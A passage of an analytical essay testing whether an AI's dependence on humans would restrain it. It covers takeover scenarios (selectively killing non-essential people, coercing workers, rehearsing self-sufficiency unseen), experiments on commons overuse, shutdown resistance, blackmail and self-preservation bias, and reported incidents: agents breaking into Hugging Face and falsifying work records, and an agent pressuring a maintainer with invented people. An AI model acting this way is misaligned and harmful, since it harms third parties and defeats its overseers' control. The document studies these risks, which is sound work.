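About half of the 55 million work in health care, food and agriculture. The industries that AI uses most directly employ far fewer.

| Industry | Essential workers in the United States, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Communications and IT | 3.2 million |
| Critical manufacturing | 2.0 million |
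| Energy | 1.3 million |
| Chemicals | 0.3 million |
| Water and wastewater | 0.1 million |

Together, these workers number about 6.9 million, or 2 per cent of the American population. This is only a rough guide to how many people AI needs, because most of these workers mainly serve other customers, and many of the people who make America's AI chips live in Asia.

Workers also need food, doctors and families. Suppose an AI needed 50 million workers worldwide, and each needed nine other people to support them. That makes 500 million people. More than seven billion others could die without depriving the AI of any labour it needed.

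But it would have to choose its victims carefully, because these workforces have few people to spare. *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015) cites estimates that a refinery would have to shut down if it lost 30 per cent of its staff, and that about 90 per cent of a water treatment plant's staff are critical. Fear also keeps people away from work. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, rice yields in Liberia fell by 12 per cent, mostly because people were afraid of infection.

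A dependent AI would therefore have a strong reason to avoid an epidemic that killed people at random. But Mulhall and colleagues recommend ways to keep vital workers safe while a disease spreads, such as workplace housing and cleaner air. An AI could use the same measures to protect only the workers it needed.

An AI could also rule the people it relies on. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while humans still did key physical jobs. In Lee's version of this scenario, people would wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI that made all the important decisions would tell them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything that people do, although he hopes nobody would put up with it.

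Such an arrangement would take away much of the workers' bargaining power. A chip engineer can threaten to leave because few others know the job, but someone who only follows instructions through an earpiece is as easy to replace as a migrant labourer in the Gulf. If the AI also controlled wages, communications and the police, its workers would find it hard to organise a strike.

Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough to do the odd jobs left over in a highly automated economy. Lee thought it would take far more, because the jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1 per cent of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Tens of millions of workers spread across the world would be hard to coerce. Cotra worries more about the point when AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because it could then rely on a small group it had threatened or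 won over.

### Whether people would see it coming

Heninger's best point may be that an AI would find it hard to secretly practice operating without people. He also thinks it would be obviously dangerous to ask an AI to prove that it could rebuild itself.

But people could watch an AI practice working without them and not be alarmed. Companies want machines that can run factories and power stations, so an AI that learned to do so would look like a successful product, and its owners would pay for the practice. Cotra expects a period when machines do most of the work and nobody is sure how much the few remaining workers matter.

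People would easily notice a full rehearsal in which every human was out of the supply chain for a year. An AI might not need a full rehearsal if it automated one site at a time, but by testing each site separately it could overlook something they all got from outside, such as a lubricant made in a single plant that people still ran.

The lean path would be easier to practise in private. For example, people might mistake two robots that could repair each other in a shed with a rooftop solar panel for a student project.

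Cotra suggests counting how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and tracking that number over time. She also suggests watching for any AI that takes steps to become more self-sufficient. Such steps would be easiest to spot when nobody had asked for them, for example if an AI secretly copied itself onto computers outside its owner's control. They would be much harder to spot inside a project that a company had approved to automate its own power supply.

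## Experiments on restraint and self-preservation in AI agents

Researchers cannot test whether an AI would spare a real society it depends on, so they run two kinds of experiments on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In one, the models control characters in small simulated worlds that collapse if the characters take too much. This tests whether agents foresee the damage they do to their own supplies. In the other, researchers tell a model that someone is about to switch it off or replace it, and look for the survival drive that the virus-and-host argument takes as its first premise.

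### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents running on the same language model share a lake. Each month, every agent privately decides how many tons of fish to catch, then learns what the others caught and discusses it with them. The fish left in the lake then double, up to a maximum of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses permanently. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep grazing a pasture and factories polluting a river.

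Starting from a full lake, the agents can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave doubles back to 100. If each takes 12 tons, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and they empty the lake in the third. An agent catches 120 tons in a year of restraint, but only 20 if the group takes all the fish at the start.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five in each setting, for up to 12 months.

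| Model | Runs in which the resource lasted 12 months | Average survival (months) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |
| Eight others, mostly smaller | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Much of the failure came from poor reasoning. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch with no group to consider, even the best model chose a sustainable amount only about 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept their resource going longer. An agent can therefore destroy something it depends on, at great loss to itself, because it miscalculates.

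When the researchers removed the monthly discussion for the four most successful models, overuse rose by about a fifth. They also tried a reminder based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They told the models that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, and average survival rose by four months. But the stated amount was the sustainable limit, which many models could not work out on their own, so the improvement may be due as much to being given the answer as to the moral question.

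Cooperation was also fragile. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

### Newer models and harder games

These scores are now largely out of date. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, and GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fish from running out for the full year in every run. The improvement on 53 per cent is smaller than it looks, because the study included only a few runs and left out the pasture and the river, which models had found harder. Most small models still ran out of fish within a month or two.

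In another version of the experiment, the agents shared a house and had to clear out rubbish before it became unlivable. The arithmetic was the same as for the fish, but nearly all the models that had overfished the lake kept the house livable. An agent that showed restraint because it had calculated what it stood to lose should do equally well in both. The agents often discussed taking turns with the rubbish, as people do with chores, but never discussed taking turns when fishing. They may have been following familiar human habits more than working out their own interests.

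Mixed groups were less reliable. One careless GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek agents learned to take less, and the lake survived. When the same careless agent was placed with four GPT-4-turbo agents, the lake collapsed after about four months. With three careless agents and two DeepSeek agents, it collapsed after the first month, before discussion could help much.

GovSim agents mostly fail by misjudging the lake, but an agent can also understand a shared resource and still exploit it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this with a public-goods game. Seven agents each receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put in their group's common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members. If all seven are in one group, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that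 gave it. Each agent therefore earns most in that round by giving nothing, although each would earn 12 tokens more if everyone gave everything than if no one gave anything.

Agents could also join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. Four ordinary models produced no free riders, defined as agents that gave five tokens or fewer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often did worse. Agents running on o1-mini were free riders 69 per cent of the time, and some explained that giving nothing maximised their own payoff, which is true within a single round.

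Other reasoning models behaved differently. OpenAI's o3-mini produced no free riders at medium effort and 30 per cent at high effort, though the high-effort figure comes from a single run. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) summarises the wider evidence as showing that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave the agents a more direct reason to protect the lake. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round and permanently leaves the game if it runs out of both fish and savings. In some runs the agents could also write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under the results. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and smaller versions of GPT-5.4, on three lakes. The table gives the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving,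 which may include runs in which the group expelled members.

| Lake | Agents without laws | Agents with laws |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough for five | 52.5% | 75% |
| Just enough, if they save early surpluses | 5% | 5% |
| Too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain on the first lake could be due to chance, given that Rehm made six comparisons. The second row matters more here. These agents could have fed everyone by planning ahead, and their place in the game depended on it, but somebody starved or the lake collapsed in 95 per cent of runs. In nearly four out of five runs, nobody lasted to the end.

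In this setting, extended reasoning raised the success rate on the poorest lake from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and in every one of those successes the group had reduced its membership. One possible explanation for the difference from the public-goods result is that longer reasoning helps an agent foresee a collapse, but also helps it see when it can profit at others' expense. Binding laws make foreseeing a collapse more useful, since an agent that proposes a catch limit knows that everyone will have to obey it.

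### Agents that can share or kill

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested whether agents try to stay alive in a world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures that gather food. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used two units of energy, staying put used one, and each food source supplied 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. They received all these rules but no instruction to survive.

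When food was plentiful, agents reproduced, and some models shared a lot. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked occasionally. The researchers then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83 per cent of trials and the two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

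Masumori and Ikegami called this evidence of genuine survival instincts. When they added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. All the reported rates are multiples of a sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the added sentence and one of six with it, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

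In another test, agents had to fetch treasure, sometimes by crossing a patch of poison. GPT-4o complied every time when the path was safe but only a third of the time when it had to cross the poison, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead. An agent that turns back may predict that it would die before reaching the treasure, so its refusal doesn't necessarily mean that it prioritizes survival over the task.

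These experiments provide little evidence about how an agent treats something it needs. The neighbour in the starvation test grows no food and repairs nothing, so the attacker loses no future supplies by killing it. The virus-and-host argument therefore would not predict restraint in that test.

### Models that expect to be switched off

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the most detailed test of shutdown resistance. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

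Instructions strongly affected how often models resisted shutdown. When the researchers told models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when it was told to comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2 per cent only when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence for catastrophic resistance. The models were doing harmless maths, most of the resistance that remained after the instructions came from one model, and a single task supports few general conclusions. He also cites a team at Google DeepMind that eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The resistance also disappeared when the team told models they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. A model that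 valued its own survival would have had especially strong reason to resist replacement, so confusion about instructions explains this result better than a survival drive does.

The confusion can still matter, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths fits the pattern Omohundro and Bostrom described. Researchers who worry about this expect clear instructions to work less well as companies train models on longer tasks, since staying in operation helps with almost any of them. Others reply that if developers can prevent the behaviour by instructing a model to put shutdown above the task, the dangerous case is a model with goals of its own that no instruction overrides. They add that the maths test does not reveal such a model.

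Another experiment is harder to explain as a model trying to finish its task. Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In a wider version of the test, most models still tried blackmail when they had no assigned goal to defend and the replacement shared their aims. Some models' reasoning cited their good service to the company or questioned its claims about the new system. However, real office email seldom presents a secret and a threat so close together, and a model trained on fiction may have been continuing the story in the expected way.

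*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models to decide on a software upgrade. Each model received the same test scores twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of its slightly better replacement. The study measured how often a model recommended keeping the current system in the first role but replacing it in the second. Across 1,000 scenarios, this rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a fast version of Grok 4, and 13 of the models exceeded 40 per cent.

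When acting as the current system, models often invented drawbacks of switching, which they dismissed after changing roles. More reasoning reduced this bias, which fell in the open model gpt-oss-20b from 70 per cent at low effort to 38 per cent at high effort. But a lawyer who argued each side of a case in turn would also score 100 per cent on this measure, even with no threat to their survival. The role swap shows that a role can distort a model's judgement, which is worrying in a system that advises on its own replacement, but it can't distinguish self-preservation from favouring whichever role the model is assigned. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) similarly warns that a small model's choice about whether to keep running does not demonstrate a motive to preserve itself.

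Rehm found that adding one note can almost completely change such choices. He asked agents on the poorest lake to vote on a law that would remove them from the game. With no note, 34 per cent accepted. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and a note telling agents to act in their own interest cut it to 2.5 per cent. On a plentiful lake, where removal would have saved nobody, only 4 per cent accepted without a note.

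Some models also protect other models. According to Fortune (2026), University of California researchers suggested this could reflect protective habits learned from human writing, or a general aversion to harming other agents. The votes in Rehm's experiment count against the second explanation. Telling voters that an expelled companion would not survive lowered support for expulsion by only 10 percentage points, while telling them that expulsion required evidence and a prior warning lowered it by 28.

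If a survival drive is this easy to turn up or down, it is a weak basis for the virus-and-host argument. A model that readily accepts its own removal may be easier to switch off, but it has less selfish reason to spare the people who keep it running. Thorstad points out that an existential catastrophe would set back many goals, so an agent with such goals might prefer shutdown to causing one. That preference could protect people even if the agent had no survival drive, provided it foresaw the catastrophe, and the lake experiments give reason to doubt that it would.

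### Testing dependence itself

Rehm came closest to varying how much an agent needs the thing it might destroy, though none of these researchers set out to do so. In one set of runs on the poorest lake, he gave the group a shared reserve of 100 units, enough to feed all five agents for nearly three of the twelve rounds. They could use it only by passing a law to distribute it. The share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and the agents almost stopped proposing to expel members.

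The reserve made the agents kinder to one another, but Rehm's measure of overfishing barely changed, from 57.7 to 57.3 per cent. If their need for the lake had been holding the agents back, a reserve should have led them to overfish more. However, they were already overfishing so often that they had little restraint to lose, and they still needed the lake for most of the game, so the result hardly tests the virus-and-host argument.

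GovSim and its successors also leave out most of the ways a society differs from a lake. Unlike fish, people can strike, bargain or cut off an agent's power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) observes that every GovSim agent has the same role and the same right to harvest, so we can learn little from the game about one powerful agent living among weaker ones. Agents also can't build their own lakes, so the game could not reveal the treacherous turn that Bostrom described.

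Any restraint the agents show may come from human writing, which contains many warnings about overfishing. Such restraint could outlast an AI's need for people, which would make it a better safeguard than the dependence that the virus-and-host argument relies on. But the same models behaved differently when the scenario involved rubbish instead of fish, or when a sentence mentioned a game, so good behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to behaviour in another.

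A more direct test would give agents a second source of food, vary how much it supplied, and tell them in advance when it would replace the lake. Even telling them which month was the last would help. Agents that spared the fish only because they needed them should catch 10 tons each for eleven months and then divide the remaining 100, for 130 tons each instead of 120. Agents that kept to 10 tons in the final month would be showing some other kind of restraint, unless they had guessed they were being tested.

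## Real incidents and how people responded to them

The best-documented AI incidents of 2026 also began as tests, but they affected companies and people who had not agreed to take part. In each case, the agents' owners had to decide what to do with the models responsible.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents and meant to isolate each one from the internet and from the others. Some found a way to leave one another messages through a service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

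Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning for the research groups METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

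Most of these agents had exercises that they could not solve in the permitted way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the exercises discussed on the board. The agents got the answers by cheating within hours, but they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, which they did not need to know. No grader read those records, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

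The agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appear to relate to the exercises. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models or datasets.

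### What the agents spared

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026).

Wijk and colleagues found a few agents that held back on ethical grounds. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but did not, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the other agents for consent to email a dataset's owner and request access, but dropped the idea when one objected that this would mean manipulating a real person.

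These were exceptions, as more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none did. One agent accepted that the attack was out of bounds but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe no agent that spared Hugging Face because it needed the company. This is consistent with the virus-and-host argument, because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers and would have kept running if Hugging Face had collapsed. One agent came closest to choosing restraint when it considered keeping a method to itself until it had read the file it wanted, "to avoid swarm and service patch". It seems to have expected Hugging Face to fix the flaw if hundreds of agents exploited it. The agent could foresee losing something useful, but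 its caution would only have helped it keep stealing.

The agents took some care of the tools they shared. They asked one another to hold off on risky changes, and one announced a countdown before replacing a file that belonged to an absent agent. Others ignored such requests, and one gave its peers only about 40 seconds to object. After an experiment permanently ended one agent's run, the others warned everyone not to repeat it.

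The agents did more damage to the services that people ran for them. On 4 July, a week before the attack, heavy use by agents knocked out the software service they relied on for supplies and messages. OpenAI investigated, found that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it with tighter limits. The outage resembles the collapse of fish stocks in an overfished lake. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on later events, so it is unclear whether any agent foresaw the outage.

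On 19 July, agents in later runs gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research systems. If dependence restrains an AI at all, it should restrain how the AI treats the company that runs it. But each agent's run would end when its exercise did, so the agent had little future of its own to protect.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. One was reluctant to lose its remaining time but went ahead, partly out of fairness. This fits Bostrom's point that software agents need not care much about any particular copy of themselves. However, many volunteers had little time left or already expected to fail, so they were not giving up much.

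### Shutdowns, pauses and a shelved release

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including most of those leading the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down, probably without anyone intending to stop the attack. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI did not link its own agents to the break-in until 20 July.

OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about the exercises, but the staff on call advised that they didn't need to be stopped. After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI restarted its cyber tests within three days.

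OpenAI stopped the exercises the same day it understood what had happened. By 23 July it had locked down the research model's weights, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a much smaller part, remained available to the public.

OpenAI also continued the wider model family. Its next public model, GPT-6 Astra, came from the same family as one of the models that had attacked the company's systems, though OpenAI had given the two different late-stage training. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It paused training again in September after another agent got round limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably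 stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

People imposed this restraint, and it was expensive for OpenAI, which removed one model because of its behavior and held back another for fear of what it might do. But a model that stayed within its limits only during testing would have passed the tests.

The law has so far played little part in the response. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under American computer-crime law, and compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that escaped. Charges would give developers more reason to watch their agents, but would also discourage them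 from publishing what they find.

### How often agents overstep

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were a small share of those OpenAI launched, but nobody has published an exact count. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has given clearer figures for a smaller incident later that month. It had given agents running on seven models a cybersecurity challenge to solve, with open internet access and the usual safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* reports 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, from 10 of the 122 runs.

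| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are not reliable estimates of how often each model would overstep elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. That agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent think it could not succeed without breaking the rules, although other agents broke them even when they had what they needed.

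In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. After about three days of this activity, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic, and the institute ended all the runs within an hour. It found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI could not tell how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

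None of these agents attacked AISI's own systems, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked the company that ran them. One possible explanation is concern for the host. A simpler one is that AISI had already given its agents internet access, while OpenAI's agents had to break through the company's defences to get it.

### Chatbot personas that ask users to spread them

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) searched hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts for people who had lost touch with reality after long conversations with a chatbot. She found a recurring type of chatbot character, or persona, that was often preoccupied with spirals and encouraged its user to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Users posted texts known as seeds to do this.

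In about 30 per cent of cases the persona went on to organise a project, according to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*. Some users compiled "spores", descriptions meant to let a persona reappear in a different model, for example after a move from GPT-4o to Claude. Lopez thought most of the personas were parasitic, but she also found that many cases were fairly benign and that psychosis was the exception.

The evidence is weak. Lopez looked for accounts that already showed the pattern, so her cases don't show how common it was or how many users ignored the persona's requests. It is also unclear whether the persona or the user drove the spread. A commenter on Lopez's post suggested that users might believe they were helping a sentient being in danger, which would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism.

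*Persona Parasitology* proposes asking what the comparison with parasites would predict. If the trade-off biologists describe applied here, a persona that left its user too ill to post would spread less than one whose user stayed well. But a persona that drove away its user's friends might spread more, if the user then spent longer online. Nobody has measured either effect. Searching public posts is a poor way to measure them, because people who become too ill to post disappear from the sample.

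GPT-4o's history is better evidence about what keeps a model in service. According to *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a post written with AI assistance, OpenAI released a version in April 2025 that its safety team had flagged as too flattering, and users who tested it came back more often. OpenAI withdrew that version within days after public complaints. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but so many users protested that it soon restored the old model for paying customers. It finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

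Users' attachment to GPT-4o kept it in ChatGPT for about six more months. This reverses the virus-and-host argument, because people's need for the model protected it. Hendrycks expected shrewd AI agents to seek such protection by making themselves essential. There is no evidence that GPT-4o was trying to do this, but a model can benefit from being hard to give up without having planned it.

### Harm that goes unnoticed

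People stopped the agents in both July incidents after noticing something wrong. But OpenAI found that training had rewarded its research model for overstepping that went unnoticed. In one training task, an agent had to give a social-media post a particular time, but the page offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and received full credit. Such behaviour became more common over one of the model's training runs. Because nobody had caught the rule-breaking, training favoured it, much as natural selection favours a useful trait.

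The threat of a penalty did not make the agents comply either. They expected disqualification for cheating, so many looked for ways to falsify the record of their work. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records, and all of these entries appeared to be small trials. This resembles Lo and Zhao's result that penalties can favour pretending, although these agents mostly had no honest way to pass.

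The agents seldom tried to hide from people, and they wrote out their plans in words that investigators could read. OpenAI says its current monitoring of such reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But if developers withdraw only the models that their monitors catch, any harmful models that the monitors miss will stay in use.

Outside checks have limits too. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their account. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the records. A commenter on their investigation called for neutral investigators with the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has.

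Clear instructions may prevent some of this harm more easily. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make agents over a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside their exercise. Instructions had a similarly large effect in the shutdown tests. OpenAI tested models that make elementary mistakes and explain their plans in writing, so its result is weak evidence about a superintelligence.

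OpenAI could also enforce its decision to shut down the research model, because it controlled the computers that ran it. Even so, it found another version from the same family still running on 29 July, four days after ordering everything to stop. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could have switched off only its own copies.
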